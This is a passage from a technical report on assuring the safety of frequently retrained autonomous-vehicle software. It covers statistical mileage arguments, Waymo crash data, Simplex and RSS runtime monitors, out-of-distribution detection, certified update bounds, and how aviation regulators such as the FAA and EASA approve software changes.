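3. Out of all the priors that fit this statement, the method finds the one that will give the lowest final confidence in the required rate.
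4. It updates that prior with the miles driven.

With no deaths, the worst prior contains only two possibilities. Either the car just meets the goal, with probability θ, or it just misses the required rate, which makes it as hard as possible to distinguish from an acceptable car. After n death-free miles:

odds that the car is acceptable = θ/(1 − θ) × exp((p − ε) × n)

If θ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence takes odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 2.11. The logarithm of 2.11 is 0.747, and dividing it by p − ε gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If θ is 10%, the same calculation gives 476 million miles. Much of the evidence for the car's safety therefore has to exist before it drives.

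### Carrying the evidence to a new version

Suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles without a death, and the operator replaces it with version B. The assessor now adds a confidence φ that B's fatality rate is no higher than A's. In the worst case, B can be unacceptable in two ways. Both versions may slightly exceed the required rate, which A's record makes less likely. Or A may be nearly perfect while B slightly exceeds the required rate, and only B's own miles are evidence against that.

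| Confidence φ that B is no worse | Further death-free miles needed on B | Time for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | none |
| 99% | about 19 million | 24 days |
| 80% | about 170 million | 7 months |

At 80%, B needs more than twice the miles that A needed. Zhao and colleagues explain this surprising result by noting that the assessor began with direct confidence in A's design but has only a comparison with A to support B. At 50%, their formula gives about 300 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock require for a car with no history.

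A monthly schedule therefore works only if the operator can be about 99% sure that each update does no harm. Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often similar changes have reduced reliability. The same 95% formula requires about 300 consecutive harmless updates, or 25 years of monthly releases, to show that fewer than 1% of updates are harmful. The operator would also have to know that each one was harmless, which is the original problem. Regression suites and staged releases can raise φ, but somebody still has to judge by how much.

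### When a better old record lowers confidence

Under this method, further clean miles on A raise confidence in B only up to a point, around 500 million miles in several of Salako and colleagues' examples, and then lower it. The best explanation for an extremely long clean record is that A is nearly perfect, and the assessor never claimed that B would match a nearly perfect A.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox with a stronger premise, *unconditional improvement*. The assessor must have confidence φ that B is no worse than A, whatever A's true rate is. More miles on A then always help, but until B has driven, they can raise confidence in it only towards φ. With φ at 92%, B would still need about 47 million miles of its own to reach 95% confidence.

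The assumption that a new version is at least as safe as the old one suits a change such as adding an independent safety monitor because, barring design errors, anything that makes the new system fail would also have made the old one fail. Retraining a network is different because it can introduce failures in cases the old version handled correctly. The operator would have to argue that the fixes outweigh the new failures, and that they would do so even if the old version were already excellent.

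Using the estimate for the old system as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* for systems that respond to separate demands, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. In one of their examples, the old system's expected chance of failure is about 1 in 1,000 per demand, and the assessor is certain that the replacement is no worse.

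| Demands the new system handled without failure | Expected failures per million demands, shortcut | Worst case that fits the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

The shortcut goes wrong because a new system that is no worse than the old one could still be mediocre in exactly those cases where the old one would have been terrible. That would be an improvement, but a mediocre system can pass many more tests before it fails than a terrible one can, so a clean record removes less doubt about the new system.

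Vague knowledge of the old system also limits how much assessors can learn from testing the new one. If the assessor can say only that the old system is probably better than 1 in 1,000, the worst-case expectation for its replacement never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many tests it passes. Littlewood and colleagues recommend that assessors also state how likely the old system is to be much better than that, if they have evidence for it.

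### Separating easy miles from hard ones

So far, a mile has been a mile, but a clean record on empty roads is weak evidence about city traffic. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, a paper from City St George's, University of London, splits the ODD into operating conditions, defined by things like road type and weather. If a car drives a share wᵢ of its miles in condition i, and has an accident rate rᵢ there, then:

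overall accident rate = Σᵢ wᵢ × rᵢ

Both quantities are uncertain, and the model updates them separately. Each car estimates its own shares from where it drives. The maker adds up miles and accidents from the whole fleet, estimates the accident rate in each condition, and sends the estimates back to the cars.

Popov looked for real accident data detailed enough to test this and found none, so the results come from an invented fleet of five cars, each driving 100 miles across five conditions. Popov's inputs imply an expected rate of 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles for every car before any driving. One car then drives 45 of its miles in the worst condition and has no accident. Its expected rate rises to 3.0 using only its own data, or 2.6 using the fleet's. The rate rises because the car turns out to drive often in the worst condition, even though its accident-free miles lower the estimate for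 that condition. Another car drives mostly in the two safest conditions, and its expected rate falls to 1.9 using the fleet's data, a difference between the cars that a fleet average would not show.

This is useful when a fleet expands to a new city, because the operator can combine the rates it already knows with the mix of conditions expected there. But the cars must classify each mile correctly and recognise when they have left the ODD. The basic model treats the rates in different conditions as independent, although one fault could cause accidents in several of them, and a condition in which nobody has driven contributes no data. It also has no variable for the software version, so miles from before an update would keep their full weight. To use the method in a fleet that retrains every month, an operator would have to add something like φ for each condition.

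### What robotaxi crash records show

The largest published record is Waymo's. Waymo reports 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas through June 2026. Compared with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance, it reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer). These figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 78 airbag crashes where they would have had 435.

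The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, studied roughly 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers.

| Source | Miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million | Serious injury or worse | 95% | 85% to 99% |
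| Waymo | 271 million | Airbag deployment | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Crashes | 68% | 60% to 76% |

The intervals are approximate and understate the real uncertainty, because they account only for the crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact. The benchmark is also the easiest part to dispute. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on autonomous driving is much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the IIHS average.

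Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than for recent cars with modern driver assistance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons over 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles that also found fewer injury crashes. Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's service has crashed much less often than human drivers.

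Waymo's record is weaker evidence about the software in its cars today because it covers years of releases. The benchmark file that Waymo (2025) lists in its release notes starts in September 2020. The mix of places where the cars drive has also changed. Phoenix accounts for 37% of the miles in Waymo's figures through March 2026, but 23% of the miles added in the next three months. An earlier version of Waymo's page used human benchmarks for surface streets only, so it gave no comparison for freeways, where the construction-zone events of 2026 took place.

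An average over such a long period can hide a bad release. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month between April and June 2026. If the software running in June had caused airbag crashes at three times the usual rate, it would have added about 10 crashes to the 78, and the published reduction would have been 80% instead of 82%.

The record is stronger evidence about the process that produces the releases. Littlewood and colleagues describe a *two-stage* model, in which each system's failure rate is a random draw from a distribution that reflects how good the development process is. Under this model, many safe releases are evidence that the process usually produces safe ones, which raises confidence in the next release if it comes from the same process. A release with a new sensor set or training method might not. The increase in confidence also depends on how much releases differ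 from each other. Outsiders can't calculate this for Waymo because the files in its release notes give miles by location, not by software version.

Operators could publish such figures, at least for common outcomes. The next table applies the 95% formula to the human rates that Waymo's figures imply. For deaths, it uses Kalra and Paddock's national rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for the example fleet |
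|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 344 days |
| Crash with serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million | 18 days |
| Crash with airbag deployment | 1.6 | 1.9 million | about 2 days |

An operator that releases monthly can thus build a meaningful record of airbag crashes and serious injuries for each release. At Waymo's average rate, the example fleet would have about 7 airbag crashes a month, and a release that tripled the rate would have about 21. For deaths, the operator has to rely on data from older versions or on indirect evidence.

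### Near misses, simulation and replayed logs

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and researchers quantify them with *surrogate safety measures*. The best known is time to collision, the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. A car 24.6 metres behind another and closing at 7.4 metres per second has a time to collision of 3.3 seconds. Others include the braking needed to avoid a crash and post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Popov mentions a model that combines three such measures and outperforms models that use one or two.

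If a type of near miss is 1,000 times as common as a death, a fleet needs only a thousandth of the miles to bound its rate, or about 8 hours of driving instead of 344 days. The operator then has to estimate the death rate from the near-miss rate, which is valid only if the ratio between them stays the same after the update. Retraining can change that ratio, as in the lane-closure example, where some abrupt errors became quiet ones. An operator can check the ratio between near misses and airbag crashes on past releases, but deaths are too rare for the same check. Zhao and colleagues reject a similar argument based on *disengagements*, moments when control passes from the car to a human driver. They consider a falling trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable as the basis for a safety claim.

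Simulation can produce crashes without hurting anybody. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated test episodes of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, with an estimated crash rate of 4.16 per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The planner received perfect information about the objects and traffic lights around it, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by faulty perception. Before a simulated rate can count in a safety claim, the operator should show that the simulator predicts the known crash rates of earlier releases, including differences between releases, because a simulator that gets the average right may still miss what an update changed. Simulation that does not meet this standard can still support θ, the confidence held before road testing.

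Replayed logs let an operator run the new version on situations the fleet has already met. Each decision then has to be judged right or wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains how to do this for a monitor that can interrupt a car's planned movement. If the monitor allowed the movement, the recording usually shows whether that was right. If it braked, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. As in shadow mode, the recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted.

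The log must also record what kind of failure occurred. In Salako and Muhammad's hypothetical example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by braking for no reason and two by missing a danger. A coarser log would show only that there were four failures. They found that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. Their example of a suitable set of decisions fixes the software version as well as the weather, junction type and speed. A new release therefore begins with no such decisions of its own, and replay can supply them only where the verdicts are credible.

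## Fixed limits around a model that keeps changing

A new release has almost no miles of its own, so an operator gains a lot if part of the safety argument doesn't depend on the release. One way to do this is to add a *runtime monitor*, a separate check that can restrict or override the learned model during operation. If the monitor keeps the car out of a certain danger whatever the model does, the evidence for the monitor still holds after each retraining.

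### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design of this kind, the *Simplex architecture*, began as a way to make software upgrades safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager refused a proven improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production. The usual protection, running identical software on several computers that vote, doesn't help with upgrades. If only one of three computers gets the new software, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect, but if two get it and it has a bug, their faulty output overrides the third computer's.

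Simplex gives the programs different jobs instead of equal votes. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe three parts:

- The *advanced controller* does the normal work. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The *baseline controller* is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe, provided it takes over in time.
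- The *switching logic* hands control to the baseline controller before the system leaves the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the baseline controller can still keep it safe.

The proof concerns only the baseline controller and the switch, so it holds for any advanced controller. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. Members of the audience could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs, but their changes could improve the control and not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a machine that deposits thin films in chip manufacturing.

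Maderbacher and colleagues warn that many papers assume a verified baseline controller, and that the guarantee does not hold if nobody has verified it. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the baseline controller in advance and relies on checks during operation instead.

### Braking for a stopped truck

Suppose a robotaxi drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a truck that has stopped in its lane. The baseline controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². Up to half a second can pass before the brakes take effect, including the interval between checks. The proof has to allow for the worst thing the advanced controller could do in that time, which is to accelerate at the car's maximum of 2 m/s².

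- During the delay, the car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- Braking from 21 m/s to a stop takes 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 metres.

The switch must therefore act while the truck is still at least 54.35 metres away. The same calculation gives about 17 metres at 10 m/s and 111 metres at 30 m/s. The recoverable region contains every combination of speed and distance where the distance is at least the minimum for that speed.

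This calculation includes the neural network only as something that might press the accelerator. A bad release could make the baseline controller brake more often, but it couldn't drive the car into the truck. However, a release that triggers ten times as many emergency stops gives following drivers ten times as many chances to hit the car from behind. The proof doesn't cover those collisions, so the operator still has to count interventions during a staged release.

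### When the monitor relies on learned perception

The 54 metres are a true distance, but the switch acts on a measured distance. Sha and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the state of the system, which is reasonable for a pendulum, but a car often gets its distances from a learned perception network. If that network overestimates the distance to the truck by 20 metres, the switch acts with 34.35 metres left. The car covers 10.25 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 24.1 metres, and can still hit the truck at about 14 m/s. If the network doesn't recognise the truck at all, the switch won't trigger the brakes.

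*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian missing from the car's internal description of the scene. All later reasoning can then be formally correct but still rest on a wrong description. In Waymo's construction-zone events, a monitor that used the cars' own perception could have helped only if the cars had recognised the zone but wrongly prioritised other hazards.

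An operator can give the monitor its own sensor, so that retraining the car's neural network doesn't change the monitor's inputs. For example, a hand-written check can use radar or lidar to detect solid objects ahead. This check can stop the car for a truck without identifying it as a truck, but it can't detect that two cones with a wide gap between them mark a closed lane. The car needs its neural network to recognise hazards like this, which exist only because of what the objects mean.

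Another option is to add a margin. If the switch acts at 74.35 metres instead of 54.35, the car can tolerate an error of 20 metres. The operator must then show for each release that the perception error stays below 20 metres, which is a much narrower task than showing that the release drives safely. Zheng and colleagues recommend dividing verification this way, so that the whole system need not be verified again if an updated component demonstrably meets the same requirements at its boundary with the rest. They add that a threshold estimated from tests remains an estimate, even when used in a formal proof.

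The proof also assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². With worn brakes that manage only 3 m/s², a car that starts braking 44.1 metres from the truck hits it at about 13 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures in general can change how the system moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer fits it.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

ASTM International, a standards organisation, adapted the idea for unmanned aircraft in its 2017 standard F3269 and extended it to aircraft in general in 2021. The standard calls the approach *run-time assurance*. A complex function, which may be a learned one, controls the aircraft until a safety monitor detects that the aircraft is about to cross a set limit. A switch then passes control to a recovery function. An input manager checks the data before the monitor uses them. Developers have to build these protective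 parts as carefully as the hazard demands, but the complex function can have much weaker evidence supporting it.

The F-16 fighter has a well-known system of this type, although it guards against a pilot's errors instead of a network's. It continually predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that climb is about to become the only way to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Its inputs are the map and the aircraft's position and motion, so retraining a network wouldn't affect them. They can still be wrong, for example if the map lacks a new tower.

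Run-time assurance needs a limit that engineers can express in measurable quantities, such as altitude, airspeed or distance from a boundary. It also needs a recovery action that works from any point on that limit. Stopping usually works for a car, provided the rest of its fleet doesn't stop at the same time, but an aircraft can't stop in the air.

### Formal rules for driving

A car's limits must also allow for what other drivers might do. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, addressed this in 2017 with *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). It expresses rules of careful driving as formulas that a monitor can check against any planned movement. The rule for following another car extends the truck example to a vehicle that is still moving:

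minimum gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's own speed, t its response time, a its strongest acceleration and b the braking it can guarantee. The car in front has speed u, and B is the hardest braking expected from it. If both cars drive at 20 m/s and B is 8 m/s², the gap is 54.35 − 25 = 29.35 metres, which the car covers in about a second and a half. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility.

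If all road users follow the rules and the assumed values are right, they provably won't collide with each other. Real road users sometimes break the rules, and then RSS guarantees only that a compliant car won't be to blame for a collision, which is less than most passengers would understand by "safe".

The assumed values are also open to dispute. If the car in front hits a wall, it stops much faster than any brakes could manage, so the gap is too short. Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast pointed out in 2019 that slopes, curves and road surfaces affect the result and can change during braking. If the robotaxi is on a wet patch where it can brake at only 3 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road, the required gap doubles to about 59 metres. If a car always kept such a gap, other drivers would tend to move into it, and the car would then have to drop back again. A 2022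 standard, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of assumption that such models need but doesn't set their values.

RSS shares the weakness of Simplex because it assumes that the car knows where everything is. Its inventors proposed combining sensing systems that fail almost independently. That helps less if the systems were all trained on recordings with the same gaps.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also watch for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ from the data the model learned from. Good test results give little assurance about such inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review the available detectors and the claims they can support in an assurance case. Before training, a detector can help show that the data cover the ODD. During testing, it can find conditions in which the model is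 unreliable, so that the operator can collect more data or narrow the ODD. On the road, it can trigger a fallback or reveal a gradual change that calls for retraining.

The simplest detectors use the model's confidence. If a sign classifier's most likely answer has a probability of 0.55 and the threshold is 0.8, the detector flags the image. Neural networks are often confident about strange images too, so other detectors measure how far the network's internal features for an image are from those for the training images. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison in which no method was best for all models and datasets.

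The review contains few measured error rates and warns that results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose. In one study it cites, a model that links images with text was over 90% accurate at recognising unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones, but the researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar categories, which a car on the road wouldn't have.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare. If one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, about 98% of its alarms will be false.

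| | Scenes | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

About 98% of the alarms are false. If each alarm triggered a request to a remote assistant, a fleet could easily build up the kind of queue that Waymo's cars encountered in San Francisco. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scenes. Hodge and colleagues consider missed detections the more important error in safety-critical uses, although they note that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

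They also criticise researchers who equate unfamiliar conditions with unsafe ones. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings can work well under a black one, while a familiar scene can contain something the model never learned properly. An assurance case can therefore use a detector to support the claim that the car detects when it leaves tested conditions, but not the claim that the car is safe whenever the detector raises no alarm.

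Unlike a braking rule, most of these detectors can't stay fixed when the model changes. Hodge and colleagues divide them into filters, which are part of the model, and wrappers, which surround it but are often specific to one model. Suppose a detector rejects signs that score below 0.8 because the old model's confidence was usually above that for familiar signs and below it for unfamiliar ones. If retraining makes the model more confident about everything, unfamiliar signs may now score 0.85 and pass. Retraining also changes the model's internal features, so they no longer match the comparison points stored by detectors that rely on them.

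Keeping the old detector can also cancel the benefit of the update. If the new model has learned to drive past a type of cone that the old one had never seen, the old detector still flags the cones and stops the car. The operator has to update the detector, measure both error rates again on the new release and revise the assurance case. Checks on the ODD, such as limits on speed or rainfall, can stay the same if they don't use the retrained model.

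### Updates that provably preserve a property

Operators can also limit the update itself. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate how far each of a model's parameters can move before a chosen property might fail, and then keep training within those bounds. The property could be at least 90% accuracy on the old test cases. They call the region where the property provably holds a *locally invariant domain*. In their experiments, this region is a box, with a lower and upper limit for every parameter.

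A model with two parameters, w and c, shows how the proof works. It calculates a score, w × x + c, and the car stops if the score is above 1.5. In one test case, x is 2 and stopping is correct. If w can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and c anything from −0.1 to 0.1, the score lies between 1.7 and 2.3, so every model within these ranges gets this case right. If w can fall to 0.7, the lowest score is 1.3, which is below the threshold, so the proof fails.

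For a neural network, the method carries such ranges through every layer and finds the worst possible output for each test case. Averaging the worst cases gives an accuracy that no model in the box can fall below on those tests. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Train the model on the old task and choose the property.
2. Enlarge the box step by step, with a penalty whenever the guaranteed accuracy falls below the required level. Save several boxes along the way and calculate the final guarantee for each.
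3. Train on the new data as usual, but after each step, move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit. If the range for w is 0.9 to 1.1 and training proposes 1.3, w becomes 1.1.
4. After the update, calculate a box for the new task too. Later updates must stay where all the boxes overlap.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training method, so it would hold even if an attacker had poisoned every new recording. But it covers only the chosen property, so a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the old test cases could still fit inside the box.

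The test cases are also only a sample, so the guarantee needs a safety margin. Under the formula that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, the margin for 95% confidence is about 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 test cases and about 1.2 with 10,000. A guarantee of 90% accuracy beyond the sample therefore requires every model in the box to reach 93.9% on a sample of 1,000. An accuracy guarantee also allows updates to break cases that the model previously got right, as long as there aren't too many.

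### What the experiments achieved

In one experiment, a small network learned handwritten digits two at a time and had to preserve its accuracy on the earlier pairs. The table shows its average accuracy on the second pair for different ways of choosing the box.

| Choice of box | Accuracy on the new digits |
|---|---|
| As large as possible | 20% |
| Some parameters fixed, chosen using old data | up to 39% |
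| Most parameters fixed, chosen using some new data | 73% |

The largest box helped little because most of its room was in directions irrelevant to the new digits. With a small sample of the new digits, the method could make room in the directions needed for the update. A fleet operator would have such a sample because it receives the recordings before it retrains the model. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 18 percentage points even in the best setting.

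The extra computation was modest. Learning two pairs of digits took 43 seconds on average, including 13 to calculate the box, while ordinary training took 16 seconds.

For larger models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only the last part. They kept an image network fixed and retrained the classifier at its end. They also took fixed text representations from commercial language models and trained a single layer on top to recognise hate speech. After training that layer on one collection of comments, they updated it on five others. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original collection, but sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new one.

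This is still far from certifying an update to a whole driving model. The calculated ranges become looser as networks get deeper and wider, because each layer adds an overestimate. To keep the guarantee, the method has to prevent the early layers from changing much. That might be acceptable if a car recognises cones correctly and only needs to respond to them differently, but the early layers may need to change if it has to learn to see a new kind of cone. The guarantee also concerns test answers, so an operator would still have to show how those answers relate to collisions on the road.

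### Room to improve

Tight limits reduce what an authority has to examine in each release, but they also restrict what a release can improve. A car that may never exceed 10 m/s needs only 17 metres to stop for the truck, and almost any new driving model could satisfy its monitor. The same limit rules out freeway driving, however much fleet data the model learns from. Keeping a model's parameters within a small box similarly protects its existing skills but prevents it from learning new ones.

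The baseline controller sometimes takes over when there is no real danger because, as Maderbacher and colleagues note, proofs often produce a recoverable region that is smaller than it could be. Their system enlarges the region during operation. When a simulated racing car is about to leave the region, the system tries to prove that the baseline controller could also recover from the new position. If the proof succeeds, the car continues and the region grows. The first lap needed many such proofs, and later laps needed about 40 each. Each proof took less than a second on a desktop computer, though the simulation treated the car as a point that could change speed instantly.

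These proofs concern the baseline controller, so they would remain valid when a new release replaced the advanced controller. A fleet could in principle collect the proofs centrally and give every car the larger region. But an error in one proof would then also reach every car and persist through later releases, so a change to the limits needs stricter review than a change to the model inside them.

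## How aviation approves each frozen version

Aviation law already requires stricter review for changes that could affect safety more. This works only if someone can tell what a change affects, which is hard for a retrained network.

### Type certificates and design changes

An aircraft maker needs a *type certificate*, a regulator's approval of a design that every aircraft of that type must match. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues it in the EU. The approved design includes the software, so a new software release changes the design even if the hardware stays the same.

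A *minor change* has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is a *major change*. In Europe, a company with an approved design organisation can classify its own changes and approve the minor ones. It normally submits major changes to EASA with evidence that the aircraft still meets the rules.

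The size of a change doesn't determine whether it is major or minor, so altering one number in a flight control program can be a major change while installing a new cabin entertainment system can be a minor one. Retraining a model that helps to fly the aircraft would usually be a major change, because retraining is meant to alter how the system behaves.

### Tracing what a software change affects

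Makers show that airborne software is acceptable mainly by following DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level C 62 and level D 26. At the upper levels, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it.

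These links make updates affordable. Suppose engineers change the height at which a landing gear warning sounds. In a *change impact analysis*, they:

1. list the changed requirements and code;
2. follow the data and the order of execution to find other functions that the change could reach;
3. check whether the program still fits its memory and time limits;
4. repeat the reviews and tests for everything affected, and use the result to help classify the change as minor or major.

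If the warning shares no data with the fuel gauge, and the computer keeps the two programs apart, the fuel gauge tests remain valid.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains why this process doesn't work for a neural network. Nobody can trace its thousands of weights to particular requirements, and retraining may change all of them, so step 2 can't rule anything out. Measuring how much of the program the tests exercise doesn't help either, because a single input can exercise every neuron. Engineers have to retest the whole model, and they may still miss new failures in cases their tests don't include. The certified parameter ranges of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could partly fill this gap, but so far only for small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

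### The A320 order of November 2025

When an authority finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same type, it issues an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict them. An emergency directive can take effect within a day or so.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down with the autopilot engaged. The crew diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital. Airbus's investigation pointed to an ELAC, one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, which was running software version L104. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. EASA described the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, but warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

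Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November, and EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. After the end of 29 November, an affected aircraft could not fly until its airline had installed an ELAC with the earlier software version, L103+. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. On most of them, a technician reloaded the old software in a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

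The incident shows how quickly a tightly regulated industry can act, though it isn't evidence about the reliability of learned models, because the ELAC runs conventional software. Technicians had to visit each aircraft, yet they finished almost all of them in about three days, roughly as fast as Tesla corrected 11,687 cars over the air in 2021. The order came 29 days after the JetBlue flight, so finding the problem took much longer than fixing it.

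The airlines could act quickly because L103+ already had approval and years of service. Boeing had no such version of the 737 MAX software to return to. The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had to rewrite the software that had repeatedly pushed the nose down. That software was also conventional, and the FAA lifted the grounding only in November 2020, 20 months later.

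### What the FAA would require of a learning fleet

The FAA roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A designer may train a new version on data recorded in service and deploy it, as long as each new version goes through safety assurance. Pooled retraining therefore fits the FAA's approach if every release is a frozen model.

The roadmap describes frequent updates as both an opportunity and a challenge. In-service data can quickly reveal a problem and show how urgent it is, but the update rate is "constrained by the need to provide safety assurance of the update". If full assurance takes six months and a company can assure only one version at a time, it can release two versions a year, however quickly it can train them. Assuring several versions in parallel would allow more releases, but each would still be six months old when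 released.

The FAA asks for methods that are sufficient for a revision and proportional to its risk, and doesn't insist that every revision repeat the whole original process. The roadmap doesn't provide such a method. For now, companies agree on criteria with the FAA project by project, preferably starting with functions whose failure would do little harm.

A system that learns in service has no fixed version to approve, so assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA mentions active monitoring and recurrent certification as possible new requirements for these systems. It gives them a lower priority and expected them to remain at the research stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027. It thought authorities might agree on methods for learned AI in highly critical functions within three to five years.

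Collision avoidance shows how a learned component can fit the existing system. According to the roadmap, the designers of the ACAS X standard replaced rules written for particular scenarios with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The learning happens before the equipment enters service, and aircraft use the finished logic without revising it after each encounter.

### EASA's limits

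EASA's guidance in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning, meaning learning in service. It also limits how critical a learned component can be. The next table compares these limits with the draft of ED-324, the planned industry standard for machine learning in aviation.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | EASA, trained on labelled data | EASA, trained on unlabelled data | Draft ED-324, labelled data only |
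|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | No | No | No |
| B | Hazardous | No | No | No |
| C | Major | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Minor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

EASA calls these limits initial because the industry has little operating experience with the guidance and there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. A computer like the ELAC, whose failure could break up the aircraft, is far outside the permitted range.

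Engineers can often give one part of a system a lower assurance level if an independent part protects against its failure. EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside a learned component. This seems stricter than ASTM F3269, the run-time assurance standard, which accepts weaker evidence for a complex function behind a monitor.

A learning fleet would also have to meet the data requirements. An applicant must be able to trace data to their origin, keep the training, validation and test sets independent, and show that the data represent the conditions in which the system will work. Recordings selected by an upload trigger would fail the last requirement if used alone, because they contain far too many hard-braking events and too few quiet errors. Clips that can't be linked to a particular unit could be difficult to trace, although EASA lets applicants define a later stage as the origin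 when the data come from outside.

Issue 02 is compatible with rapid development. It recommends automated pipelines for building and testing models, version control so that only approved models enter service, and checks for *model drift*, in which conditions gradually move away from those in the training data. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore retrain every week and submit only the best candidate each year.

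### From guidance to rules

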